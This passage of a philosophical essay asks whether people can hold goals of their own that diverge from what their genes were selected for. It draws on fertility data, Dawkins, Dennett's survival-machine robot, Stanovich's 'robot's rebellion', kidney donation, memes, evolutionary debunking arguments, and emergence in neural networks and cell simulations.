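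Speed alone does not decide the outcome, however, because a weak pressure can eventually prevail if it continues after a strong one stops. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues, which Colleran describes, people who prefer large families always take over eventually if children faithfully adopt their parents' preferences. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of living keep appearing that draw people away from those preferences. In the numerical model above, small-family norms would therefore have to keep attracting converts from large families. People who resist conversion, whether because of their genes or because they belong to a close community like the Amish, would become more common in every generation.

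The evidence since Colleran wrote supports the cultural side for now. In 2016 demographers were discussing a modest rise in fertility in some of the most developed countries, and Colleran considered whether this meant selection was starting to catch up. The European Union, Canada, Japan and the United States have all since recorded new lows. Of the 236 countries in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's analysis, 219 have a downward trend of their own, and none of these trends is levelling off. A lasting recovery remains possible over centuries, but forecasting that far ahead also requires assuming that people's jobs, beliefs and reproductive technology will keep favouring the same genes.

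Even a full recovery in birth rates would not show that people had come to want what their genes are selected for. Selection could raise birth rates by making people fonder of babies, less ambitious or more careless with contraceptives. Any of these would be a new proxy motive or a change in the strength of an old one. Colleran mentions that selection may now be shaping minds to value reproduction itself above status. That would bring people's aims closer to the as-if goal of their genes, but wanting many children is still different from wanting to spread one's genes.

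### What small families reveal about motives

Fitness is relative, so a low national average does not by itself mean that anyone is failing to maximise it. If every couple in a country had one child and none could raise more, their fitness would be equal. Comparing people within one society gives better evidence. In Sweden, people who had more children left proportionally more descendants, yet most people stopped at one or two. Helping relatives does little to make up for having few children. A childless aunt can raise her inclusive fitness through her nieces and nephews, but only if her siblings have more children because of her, and in countries with a fertility rate of 1.3, most siblings are also having few.

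This is strong evidence that behaviour in rich societies does not maximise fitness, but much weaker evidence about what people want. Sarah Harris, a mother in Vermont who appears in NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), had a daughter at 37 and lost her job four months later. She stopped at one child because of the cost of raising a child. In another era, she said, "I might have had more children." Her birth count is the same as that of a woman who had always wanted exactly one child, or of a couple who tried for a second and couldn't conceive.

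Contraceptive use is just as ambiguous. Colleran points out that a couple may use contraception to do more for the children they have, or because they would rather spend their time on work or education. For most of history, large families did not show that people wanted many children either, because couples who wanted sex had few reliable ways to avoid pregnancy.

Low fertility does not even rule out a desire to spread one's genes. A father might want as many descendants as possible but have only one child, believing that a single rich, well-educated son will found a dynasty. The Swedish data suggest that he would be wrong about how to reach his goal, but he would still have that goal. We could test whether he really wanted as many descendants as possible by showing him the figures and seeing whether he started planning a larger family. Parents who send their only child to a good school so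 that she will have an interesting life would have no reason to change their plans.

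## Whether people can reason their way to goals of their own

Parents who give an only child a good education so that she will have an interesting life are pursuing something other than the spread of their genes, but they may never have compared the two aims. At the end of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins made the bolder claim that people can recognise what their genes were selected for doing and deliberately do something else.

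Dawkins wrote that "we, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He based this claim on people's foresight. Suppose animals can either fight over food or share it. They might all be better off if they all shared, but a lone fighter among sharers does best, so genes for fighting spread. People can foresee this and work out together how to keep the peace.

Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin, who opposed genetic explanations of human behaviour, accused Dawkins of relying on a free will separate from the body, like Descartes's soul. Dawkins replied in a later edition that genes have only a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can override. He argued that his critics presumably accept that sexual desire evolved, yet can restrain their own when necessary. He saw nothing dualist in such restraint, and described contraception as a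 similar small rebellion against our genes.

His reply deals with the charge of dualism, but it doesn't explain how a brain that genes helped to build could work against them. "Rebel" makes sense if it means acting on a represented goal while knowing that this doesn't serve the as-if goal of one's genes.

### Dennett's robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, showed how a made thing could acquire aims that conflict with the purpose it was made for. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but someone might build a motorway there. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.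 Dennett compares the fixed capsule to a plant and the robot to an animal.

You won't be able to steer the robot, so it has to find fuel, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. Other people may have built robots too, and yours will have to judge when to compete with them and when to form alliances. It will need to set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve and some of which may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade yours to stop protecting you and serve a different cause. You could lower that risk by giving the robot a fixed list of rules, but then it would cope badly with anything you didn't foresee.

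Dennett argued against philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor, who held that a machine's states have meaning only because its makers and users give them one, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replied that, by that reasoning, our thoughts are in the same position as the robot's, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. He concluded that our purposes derive from those of our genes but may well diverge from them. Spreading genes is the original reason we exist, but we can learn to ignore it and decide for ourselves what is most worth pursuing.

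This seems to make real purposes depend on pretend ones, since genes can't represent anything. Dennett answers that selection can favour a design for a reason without anyone having that reason in mind. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood well, not because of their rhythm. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being dumbfounded that many philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

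His conclusion about divergence doesn't depend on his theory of meaning. Fred Dretske, another of his opponents, thought a robot could acquire meanings of its own by learning, and such a robot could also come to neglect its owner.

Dennett's other example, a vending machine, suggests that a desire need not always "really" be about whatever selection favoured it for. American engineers build the machine to accept quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size, weight and metal. Once a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts those coins, its job is to detect them, and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. By the same reasoning, a person can put an evolved capacity to a new use, and its history doesn't make the old use the true one.

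An important difference between the robot and us is that its owner wanted to wake up in 2401 and would suffer if it wandered off, whereas genes have no wishes. So while the robot might owe its owner some loyalty, a woman who has no children has not wronged her genes.

### Stanovich on short and long leashes

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich started from Dawkins's remark and set out to explain what such a rebellion would require of a human mind. He borrowed the biologist E. O. Wilson's image of genes keeping culture on a leash. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in a review also called *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains how he uses it. A bacterium is on a short leash because its genes may specify exactly how it responds to each condition, much as a driver controls a car. Engineers can't drive a vehicle on Mars that way because signals take too long to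 arrive, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them on its own.

On Stanovich's account, people have both kinds of control. Hunger, sexual arousal and many gut reactions are on a short leash and start automatically when triggered, while slower, analytic reasoning is on a long one. In an interview on Point of Inquiry (*Keith Stanovich*, 2007), he gave two reasons why automatic responses can fail the person who has them. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, even when it harms the person, and it took place in environments unlike ours. A rush of fear in a dark alley may still be useful, but that kind of quick feeling is a poor guide to investing for retirement, a decision our ancestors never faced.

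In a later interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich said that the great majority of automatic responses are highly rational. They are most likely to mislead us in what he calls hostile environments, where the usual cues point the wrong way or other people arrange them for their own advantage. A supermarket checkout lined with chocolate would be an example.

Stanovich describes simply being rational as the first stage of the rebellion, because a rational person chooses whatever best serves her own goals. This overstates what rationality can do. The fertility doctor who secretly fathered his patients' children may have reasoned very efficiently about how to spread his genes. Reasoning about means doesn't change a person's goals, so the rebellion depends mostly on Stanovich's second stage, in which people examine the goals themselves.

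Here he draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Of two addicts who take the same drug equally often, one may never think about the craving while the other wishes it would go away. Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which ones it has a "wanton". A passage from a later book by Stanovich, quoted in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, adds a third level. John smokes, and he would prefer not to want to. If he asks himself whether the craving or the wish to be free of it matters more to him, he may side with the wish, and then he will have more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. But he may find that he cares more about smoking, and in time the wish to stop may fade. Either way, his desires will conflict less, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration.

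To examine a goal, a person must be able to think about it without acting on it. Stanovich calls this decoupling. The mind makes a copy of the goal, keeps it separate from what the person is trying to do, and works out what would happen if she adopted it. This takes effort, and a person who can do it may not bother. His paper *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* suggests that people do it because of a further motive, "the desire to act in accordance with reasons", and that some people have more of this motive than others.

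### Deciding to give a kidney to a stranger

Arthur Ward teaches bioethics at Michigan State University. For several semesters he assigned his students an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had given a kidney to a stranger. Matthews argues that thousands of Americans die each year for lack of a kidney, while a healthy person can live well with one and donate the other at little risk. In *A Life-Saving Philosophy Professor*, Ward recalls learning to present this argument in a neutral, even distant way. In Stanovich's terms, the goal of donating a kidney was decoupled, because Ward could examine it without having it.

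Then one summer it occurred to Ward that he could realistically donate a kidney himself, and he couldn't stop thinking about it. He sought his family's acceptance and spent about four months in contact and tests with a transplant centre before surgeons removed his left kidney. Two other people agreed to donate because he had, so three patients received transplants. Ward thinks he hadn't donated earlier mostly because he lacked imagination.

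A person can accept an argument and not act on it for years. In *Altruistic Kidney Donor*, Jacob Mountain describes accepting the case for donation at college, discussing it in the common room and then forgetting it. In January 2021 he read a tribute to a man his own age who had shared his ideals and, unlike him, had lived by them. The man's death shocked Mountain into starting the donation process the next day. The argument was no stronger than before, but he felt differently about ignoring it. This fits Byrnes's account, in which an idea moves us only through the feelings it has come to arouse. Mountain's goal has grown since the operation, and he has spoken to colleagues about donating and pressed his employer for better donor leave.

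Like any sacrifice for someone unrelated, such a gift doesn't help the donor's genes spread unless the admiration it earns brings the donor a mate or allies. Ward admits that people are very nice to donors and that giving feels good. He told few people until the operation was close, which suggests that he wasn't doing it for praise, though he later wrote about it for other philosophers. Even if selection favoured generosity because it brought a good reputation, a person can want to save a stranger for the stranger's sake.

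Donors may also have been unusual to begin with. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* found that people who had performed extraordinary acts of altruism valued the welfare of socially distant people more than a comparison group did. It used a test of how much money people would give up for someone else. That amount, *v*, usually falls with social distance according to the formula *v* = *V*<sub>0</sub>/(1 + *kN*), where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the undiscounted amount, *N* is social distance, from 1 for a spouse or child to 100 for a stranger, and *k* measures how quickly generosity declines. With *V*<sub>0</sub> at $100 and *k* at 0.05, a person would give up about $95 for a spouse and $17 for a stranger. With *k* at 0.01, the amounts would be about $99 and $50.

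They don't seem to care any less about people close to them. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that altruists cared more than others about harm and suffering but valued loyalty to their own group just as much. Neither comparison shows whether the concern came before the act. If it did, the argument for donating gave these people a new way to act on sympathy they already had. Donating is still a new goal, but one could object that evolution supplied everything the reasoning had to work with.

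### Whether evolved reasoning can serve other ends

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby object to the standard that Stanovich applies. In *Adaptationism* (2021), they accept that methods from mathematics and economics help with new problems, such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets, but they see no justification for measuring human rationality by these modern goals. Stanovich complains that evolutionary psychologists excuse errors of reasoning as adaptations to an ancient world.

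Cosmides and Tooby judge a mental mechanism by whether it does what selection favoured it for doing, while Stanovich judges it by whether it gets people what they want. A tendency to make hasty judgements could meet the first standard because it kept a woman's ancestors alive, yet fail the second because it lost her her savings.

The objection is stronger against a further claim. According to Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West hold that the main function of analytic reasoning concerns normative rationality, meaning how people ought to reason, rather than evolutionary rationality. If "function" means the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, this is hard to believe. Reasoning takes time and a brain that uses a lot of energy, so it is unlikely to have evolved unless it usually helped people survive and reproduce.

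A general ability to reason can't easily be confined to the problems that made it useful. People who can imagine next winter's hunger and store food can also imagine a life without children and decide that they would like it. Selection could prevent this only by producing a mind that checked every plan against fitness, which no animal has the information to do. Our evolved reasoning may still favour conclusions that flatter us or suit our friends. A donor who wonders whether he gives only for praise can't tell by introspection, but he can notice whether he still gives when nobody is likely to find out.

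### Judging desires by other desires

When John decides he would rather not want to smoke, he relies on other desires, perhaps to stay healthy or to see his children grow up. Natural selection helped shape those desires too, so it looks as if one evolved desire has merely outweighed another.

Stanovich accepts that nobody can step outside all their desires and judge them from neutral ground. He compares judging one's desires to repairing a boat at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who can't bring the boat ashore can still replace a rotten plank while standing on the others, and later replace the ones they stood on. They could lose everything if a plank they stand on is rotten. Stanovich points out that scientists similarly use some instruments and theories to test others, and that science has made great progress without a certain foundation.

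The comparison makes desires look somewhat easier to correct than they are, because a bad desire need not produce anything like a wrong theory's failed prediction. But it still answers the objection, because natural selection can contribute to every step in a change of desires without favouring the result. For example, a smoker's love for his children may lead him to give up cigarettes, and his new health may then lead him to take up mountain walking.

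A person's highest-level judgement should not always prevail, either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's sympathy for Jim stops him, and most readers think that his sympathy was right and his principle wrong. According to Stanovich, Huck had absorbed the principle from the people around him without examining it.

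Blackmore challenges Stanovich more strongly. He agrees with her that there is no inner self in the brain directing events, only genes, ideas and the human organism, which he calls the vehicle. She ended a book of her own with the words "there is no one to rebel," and she asks why reasoning should serve the vehicle's interests. In her view, someone might rationally put the Earth's ecosystems first, or the survival of human genes, or great works of science and literature.

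Blackmore is right that being rational doesn't commit a person to her own comfort or survival. Ward wasn't irrational to give up an organ. But a woman who puts forests before people still has a goal that she represents and acts on, and it may well conflict with the as-if goal of her genes. Blackmore's examples widen the range of goals that people could adopt without undermining the claim that people can adopt them. A brain can compare desires and change its plans without a small observer inside it.

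### Ideas as replicators

Huck's case shows that a goal can escape the influence of genes without coming from anyone's reflection. People inherit many aims from their culture without choosing them. Dawkins suggested that ideas, tunes and habits might themselves be replicators, copied from brain to brain, and called them memes. Like genes, memes would have goals only in the as-if sense.

Richard Dawkins used celibacy as an example of an idea that can spread even if the people who hold it have no descendants. A gene that made its carriers celibate would normally die out. But if marriage takes up time that a priest could spend influencing the young, an ideal of celibacy might spread better than an ideal of marriage. The priest's happiness affects this only if it changes how well he teaches. Stanovich concludes from such cases that a belief can spread without being true or doing its holder any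 good, though he grants that most beliefs probably spread because they help people in some way.

Giving a kidney to a stranger has also spread from person to person. Matthews had wanted to donate since reading a *New Yorker* article by Larissa MacFarquhar in college, according to *Dylan Matthews donated a kidney to a complete stranger*. His own article then reached Ward, and it also set in motion the donation described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Left Kidney*. One could describe all three men as hosts to an idea that leads people to donate a kidney and then write about it, which can spread the idea to their readers.

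Stanovich proposes some tests for ideas. People should be wary of ideas that harm them, and of desires that would rule out most others they might form later, as the desire to join a cult can. They should prefer beliefs that are true. They should be most suspicious of any idea that discourages people from examining it, for example by requiring faith. People accept that blood circulates without being told to have faith in it.

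The case for donating holds up fairly well, because its claims about risk can be checked and Ward's friends questioned him freely. One friend asked what he would do if a relative later needed a kidney, which is a fair point, since he can donate only one. The test about harm is less helpful. Applied strictly, it would rule out any sacrifice, even one a person would endorse after long thought. It works better as a warning to examine the decision closely than as a reason to refuse.

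These tests are ideas too, and so is the science behind them. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes* describes science as "itself a meme" that might help us to filter the others. As with the boat at sea, people have to use some ideas to examine others, but they are no worse placed to do this than to examine their desires. It is also doubtful how far ideas behave like genes. Dawkins admitted that people change an idea almost every time they pass it on, and he later wrote that he was not sure human culture has what a Darwinian process needs. Ward spent several semesters going over the argument with students before he acted on it, rather than simply copying Matthews.

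### Where a goal comes from and whether it is worth having

If every goal comes from genes, upbringing or other people's ideas, then people can have goals of their own only if a goal with outside causes can still count as theirs. Suppose a company slips you a pill that makes you long for its brand of watch. Once you found out, you would probably want to be rid of the longing. A mother who learns that natural selection shaped her love for her son probably wouldn't want to be rid of that love. Both desires came from outside, but the mother's love fits with the rest of what she cares about, and she still wants it after learning where it came from. This is a good sign that the goal is hers, but not proof, because thorough enough indoctrination could also teach people to approve of what it had done to them.

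Whether the goal is worth having is a separate question. Philosophers have argued that evolution gives us reason to doubt our values, and Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate these debunking arguments with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but you are no longer justified in holding it. Debunkers say that natural selection, like the pill, shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct, so we aren't justified in holding them.

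Joyce argues that the human moral sense evolved because it helped people cooperate, which would explain our moral beliefs whether or not any of them were true. Sharon Street adds that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that selection favoured were also the right ones.

Critics reply that the argument would undermine our other beliefs too, since selection also shaped the abilities behind them. A debunker can answer that an ancestor who was wrong about where the lion was might have been eaten, while nothing comparable happened to one who was wrong about justice. Others think that when an argument would overturn a very large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to doubt the argument. Some accept that evolution distorted our values but think reflection can correct them,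 as it can correct an optical illusion. Defenders of the more sweeping arguments will say that reflection relies on the same distorted values.

Street herself avoids the problem by denying that moral truths are independent of us. She thinks they are whatever would follow from people's values if those values were worked out by a certain procedure. This makes them similar to the rules of etiquette. Our attitudes determine what those rules are, so nobody thinks evolution could have caused us to get them all wrong. The drawback of her view is that creatures with a different evolutionary history might have had different moral truths.

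Other arguments challenge only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines our reasons for favouring ourselves but not our reasons for caring about everyone impartially. If they are right, learning about evolution should make Ward more confident in his decision. But Mountain, like many donors, was moved by Singer's comparison with a child drowning in a pond, whom anyone would feel obliged to rescue. That feeling probably comes partly from evolved sympathy. A debunker who trusts it needs to explain why it is more reliable than the feeling that one's own family comes first.

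Many goals don't depend on any belief that an argument of this kind could undermine. A man who restores clocks in the evenings because he enjoys it needn't believe that clocks matter to anyone else. And if evolution did discredit all our values, that would not make spreading our genes the one sound aim. Dale and Saad observe that the most ambitious version of the argument also undermines any judgement about what should replace the values it rejects. Someone who accepted it would have no better reason to father twenty children than to give a kidney to a stranger.

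## Whether a person's goals are more than the sum of the genes' goals

A man who decides to give a kidney to a stranger decides with his brain, which consists of cells that his genes helped to build. One might conclude that his goals must come down to what his genes are doing. A common reply is that a person's goals are emergent, meaning that they belong to the whole person rather than to any part, and depend on how the parts are organised. Whether this reply separates his goals from the as-if goals of his genes depends on what "come down to" means.

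### Three claims about reduction

Someone who says that a person's goals reduce to something simpler may be making any of three claims:

- A person consists of nothing beyond physical parts.
- Anyone who knew everything about those parts and their arrangement could predict the person's goals.
- Genes alone explain the person's goals.

One can accept the claims about physical parts and still reject the one about genes, because genes are only some of a person's parts. A brain also contains synapses whose strengths changed during yesterday's conversation. A physicist predicting a woman's every wish from the state of her brain would have to know those strengths, which her genome doesn't record.

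Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but we can find it only by working through those interactions. A traffic jam, for example, can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Nobody could discover this by studying one car, but a computer simulation of many cars reproduces it. A property is strongly emergent if it would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them.

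If human goals were strongly emergent, nobody could predict them from a person's parts, even in principle. Genes alone could not explain them either, since genes are among the parts. If the goals were weakly emergent, we could not work them out by studying the parts one at a time, but they might still be predictable in principle from the parts taken together. Weak emergence also leaves open how much the genes explain. In either case, a person could consist entirely of physical parts.

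*So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?* (2010) describes the argument of critics who object to giving the whole any causal role of its own. Suppose a woman's thirst depends on the state of her brain cells and leads to a new state in which she is walking to the kitchen. The critics hold that "her thirst caused it" is shorthand for "the earlier state of the cells caused the later one". They may be right, but the earlier state is a state of her whole brain, including everything she has learned about where the kitchen is. Their argument therefore reduces her thirst to the state of billions of cells, but not to her genes.

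### Two networks that pass the same test

Weak emergence matters to the question of human goals because selection can favour what a brain does in familiar conditions without determining what it will do in new ones. Watson (2023) illustrates this in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* with two tiny artificial neural networks. Each has two inputs, A and B, two units in the middle and one output unit. A unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Both networks learn "exclusive or", the rule that the output should be on only when exactly one input is on.

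One unit can't compute this rule by itself. If we plot A along one side of a square and B along the other, a single unit divides the square with one straight line. The output should be on at two opposite corners and off at the other two, so no single straight line can separate the two pairs. Two middle units provide two lines, which can be drawn in more than one way.

In the first network, one middle unit detects "A but not B", the other detects "B but not A", and the output is on if either unit is on. In the second, one middle unit detects "at least one", the other detects "not both", and the output is on only if both units are on. Suppose the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and each middle unit's dividing line lies midway between the corners it separates. Then the first network's output is on when A and B differ by more than 0.5, and the second's is on when their sum is between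 0.5 and 1.5.

| A | B | Difference | Sum | Network that uses the difference | Network that uses the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | on | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | off | off |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | on | on |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | off | on |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | off | on |

The top four rows are the training examples, and both networks get all of them right. But the difference network is on in a quarter of the square, while the sum network is on in three quarters of it, including that same quarter, so they give opposite answers for half of all possible inputs.

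We also can't infer what any one unit does from the network's success in training. A unit can respond to both inputs in eight ways, and Watson notes that either middle unit could respond in any of these ways in a network that follows the rule perfectly. The units acquire their roles together. If one happens to drift towards "A but not B" early in training, the network makes fewer errors when the other moves towards "B but not A".

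Watson shows that the training examples alone don't determine how the network will treat new inputs. A fifth example at the centre of the square would have ruled out one of the two networks. But he goes too far in concluding that only the history of the network as a whole explains what it computes. By his own account, a slight difference near the start can decide which arrangement develops. Unless chance enters the training, the starting strengths of all the connections, the examples and the learning rule together determine the result.

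Natural selection leaves similar gaps. Two young birds may both help their parents feed the chicks in the nest, one from an urge to feed whatever begs and the other from an understanding of relatedness. They would do equally well until a cuckoo laid an egg in the nest. Our ancestors never encountered contraceptive pills or kidney transplants. Either a desire for sex or a desire for descendants could have led them to have children, so we can't infer from their success which desire their descendants would act on once contraception let people have sex without having children.

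However, a response that selection never tested may still depend entirely on genes. If an animal inherited the exact connection strengths of the difference network, its genome would determine how it responded at the centre of the square, even if no ancestor had ever been there. The argument that genes leave a person's goals open therefore also depends on the human genome being far too small to list the brain's connections, and on evidence that experience determines many of them.

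### Wholes that resolve conflicts among their parts

A system doesn't have a goal just because it is hard to predict. Watson's account of goals begins with a ball rolling downhill, which stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is a deeper valley beyond the next ridge. If an object instead climbed out of the hollow towards the deeper valley and reached it, it would have taken a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Watson regards this as the mark of goal-directed behaviour.

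Watson takes the goals of the parts as given, in answer to the obvious objection that nobody has said that lower is better. He asks whether the parts get more of what they were already pursuing under their current organisation than they would under a different one. The usual obstacle is conflict between the parts, which he calls frustration.

Two hunters, for example, can each catch a hare alone, worth one meal, or catch a deer together, worth three meals each. A man who hunts deer alone catches nothing. If both hunt hares, they have two meals between them, and neither gains by switching alone. If one switches to deer, the total falls to one meal, and if the other then joins him, it rises to six. Two men who have learned to rely on each other can get past the stage when only one has switched. Together they can then catch a deer, which neither could do alone, and each is better off by his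 own standard.

Watson also describes how such an organisation could arise without a designer. In simulations he ran with colleagues, the units of a network influence one another until no single change would reduce the conflict. An occasional shock then scrambles their states, and they settle again. Each time, the connections change slightly to reinforce whatever combination of states the network has settled into, which makes frequently reached combinations easier to reach again. Better combinations tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the network gradually gets better at resolving the original conflicts and sometimes finds good combinations it has never been in before. Simulated individuals that act only in their own interest can produce the same effect by adjusting how much attention they give each relationship.

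The process doesn't require an overall score, but good solutions must be easier to find by chance than bad ones. Watson says this is generally true when the conflicts are simple, such as those between pairs of units. When it isn't true, the same learning would entrench a bad arrangement.

This account gives little support to the claim that people's goals depart from those of their genes. Watson counts a whole as more of an agent than its parts to the extent that it helps the parts do what they already do. If the parts are genes and what they "do" is spread, a woman who has no children and doesn't help her relatives have any is a poor agent by this measure, however carefully she has planned her life. If the parts are her desires, she may be an excellent one, because her plans let her satisfy more of them. Watson accepts that the answer changes with the choice of parts.

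### From staying alive to making a pattern

The biologist Michael Levin has applied similar ideas to bodies. A cell keeps its internal conditions steady by measuring them and acting to reduce any difference from a set value. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes that cells joined by gap junctions, channels through which they exchange signals, can do the same on a larger scale. Together they can measure a wider area, store a more complex target, such as the shape of an organ, and grow or move until they reach it.

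In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (2023), Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, tested this idea in a simulated sheet of cells. Each cell must keep its energy above zero. It starts with 70 units and loses 0.8 at every step, plus another 0.25 whenever it changes colour. Its colour depends on how much of a signalling molecule it contains: up to 5 units make it red, 5 to 10 white, and more than 10 blue. The sheet begins entirely blue, and the target is three equal stripes of blue, white and red. Producing this pattern is a standard problem in developmental biology, known as the French flag problem.

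Every cell in a sheet runs a copy of the same small neural network. The network receives 11 numbers, including the cell's energy and its similarity to its neighbours, and controls how much of the colour molecule the cell passes on and how far its gap junctions open. It can also make the cell release a second molecule, called stress, and a third that reduces the second. Neither affects colour directly, so the networks could evolve to use them as signals or to ignore them. The networks evolved for 250 generations in populations of 350, and a sheet's fitness was the percentage of its cells with the right colour during 100 steps of development.

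The team concentrated on one evolved network, which it chose because stress had become an important signal in it.

| Condition, averaged over 20 runs | Match with the flag |
|---|---|
| Normal development | 94.4% |
| Development with stress held at zero | 67.3% |
| Sheet left to run for 1,000 steps | 87.7% |

In a typical run, the pattern was almost complete after 90 steps, with four cells the wrong colour. When the team turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the sheet restored the stripe within ten steps. When the team turned the whole stripe white, the sheet could not recover and died. In one long run without interference, the sheet stayed stable for almost 200 steps after completing the pattern, then drifted away from it and returned several times.

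Evolution had not selected for repair or for survival beyond step 100, so these abilities are by-products. The team, however, wrote the flag itself into the fitness score and made each cell's energy supply depend on how close its stripe was to the target. The network also receives a number measuring how far the cell's patch of colour is from the size of a full stripe. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can find rules that lead cells to a body-wide target when that target determines which sheets reproduce and which cells get energy. It doesn't show a group of cells acquiring a target of its own.

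Stress also does not play the same role in every network. Of ten evolved networks that scored above 90 per cent, only one depended on stress to survive, and three did better without it. When the team changed the target pattern halfway through development, the network that depended on stress matched 89 per cent of the new pattern, against an average of 73 per cent for the other nine. The team found this difference statistically significant, but it rests on a single network. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (2024), a later model of the same idea, leaves the question of how living tissues detect and share stress to future experiments.

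The simulated sheet's late changes led Pio-Lopez and colleagues to look for similar changes in planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. They cut fragments from worms and treated the fragments for three days with a drug that stops a head from forming. Biologists had assumed that the resulting headless worms were in their final form. The team followed 181 of them until they died, and 22 per cent, about 40, changed shape four weeks or more after the cut, with no new injury or treatment. About 24 of these grew a normal head. Others grew a head at the wrong end or an outgrowth with no head, and a few began to form heads as late as 18 weeks after the cut.

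These late changes were measured, and they are surprising. The claim that the worms and the simulation share a process is an interpretation, based mainly on the long pause before each changed. The simulated sheet had reached its target, then moved away from it and returned, whereas the worms had spent weeks in an abnormal shape. Most of the worms never changed.

Kidney tubules in newts are further evidence that bodies can reach the same form by different routes. Normally, eight to ten cells join to make a tubule. Levin's *Darwin's agential materials* (2023) describes newts with extra copies of the whole genome and very large cells, in which a single cell bends around itself to make the tube. A biologist who thought of the tube as a target might have predicted this, but knowing only how normal cells fit together would not have been enough.

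To justify speaking of goals, Levin and Resnik (2026) argue in *Mind Everywhere* that a system counts as having a goal whenever treating it that way helps people predict and control it. They accept that a physical mechanism lies behind every case and count even a thermostat as an agent. As evidence that the approach is useful, they mention a vertebrate's leg that took a year and a half to regrow after a one-day stimulus. Bourrat and Barron complain that readers can't always tell whether Levin means that cells really have goals or only behave as if they did. A newt's kidney cell can reach a target without representing it as a person represents a plan, so success in controlling cells doesn't show that they want anything.

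### Genes and the levels above them

Watson also argues that we can't explain an animal's evolution by adding up a separate history for each gene, because an allele's effect on fitness depends on the rest of the animal. For example, biologists might explain an allele by observing that it makes the retina more sensitive to light, which helps an animal see predators and survive. The same allele might be harmful in an animal that lives underground.

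Gene-centred biologists can agree that a gene's effects depend on the rest of the animal and still reject the conclusion that a person's goals are more than the sum of the genes' goals. The rest of the animal also develops under the influence of inherited genes. Some of these switch other genes on and off, and selection acts on them too. The journalist David Dobbs had argued that discoveries about gene regulation made the selfish gene idea out of date. Why Evolution Is True's *The “selfish gene” redux* (2014) replied that regulatory genes also behave "selfishly" if they are subject to adaptive evolution. On this view, the organisation of an eye results from many alleles, each of which spread because it did well in bodies that already contained the others.

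That is a good answer for any organisation that parents pass on through their genes, but it doesn't cover what a person learns. If a girl comes to love chess, the changes in her synapses don't enter her eggs, so selection can't build on them. Selection may have favoured the ability to learn and the pleasure of winning, but it didn't determine whether she would love chess or the violin.

The physiologist Denis Noble rejects the gene-centred view more thoroughly. His principle of biological relativity holds that no level of organisation, whether genes, cells, organs or the whole organism, has causal priority over the others. His main example is the heartbeat. Proteins in the membrane of a heart cell let electric charge through, which changes the voltage across the whole cell, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the proteins. In *The principles of systems biology*, Noble and Bourret (2026)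 describe a computer model in which holding the voltage constant also stops the rhythm in the proteins, so the rhythm comes from the loop as a whole rather than from any protein in it.

Noble, Tasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*, explain that the levels contribute in different ways. Equations describe how the molecules move and react, but solving them also requires knowing the starting state and the surrounding conditions, and higher levels set many of these. A person who decides to become an athlete changes the conditions inside her own muscle cells. Noble and colleagues show identical twins, one a distance runner and the other a weightlifter, with strikingly different bodies. They also report that training can slow the heart by reducing the activity of a gene for one of the pacemaker proteins, which cuts the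 current through that protein by as much as half.

The twins are good evidence that genes alone don't explain what a person becomes. But they don't rule out that someone who knew everything about both twins' brains, bodies and surroundings could have predicted all that happened. Noble's heart model is a calculation from the parts and their arrangement, so it illustrates weak emergence. Noble and Bourret go further when they describe a conscious action as "more a commitment than a physically determinable act", and the heart model doesn't support that.

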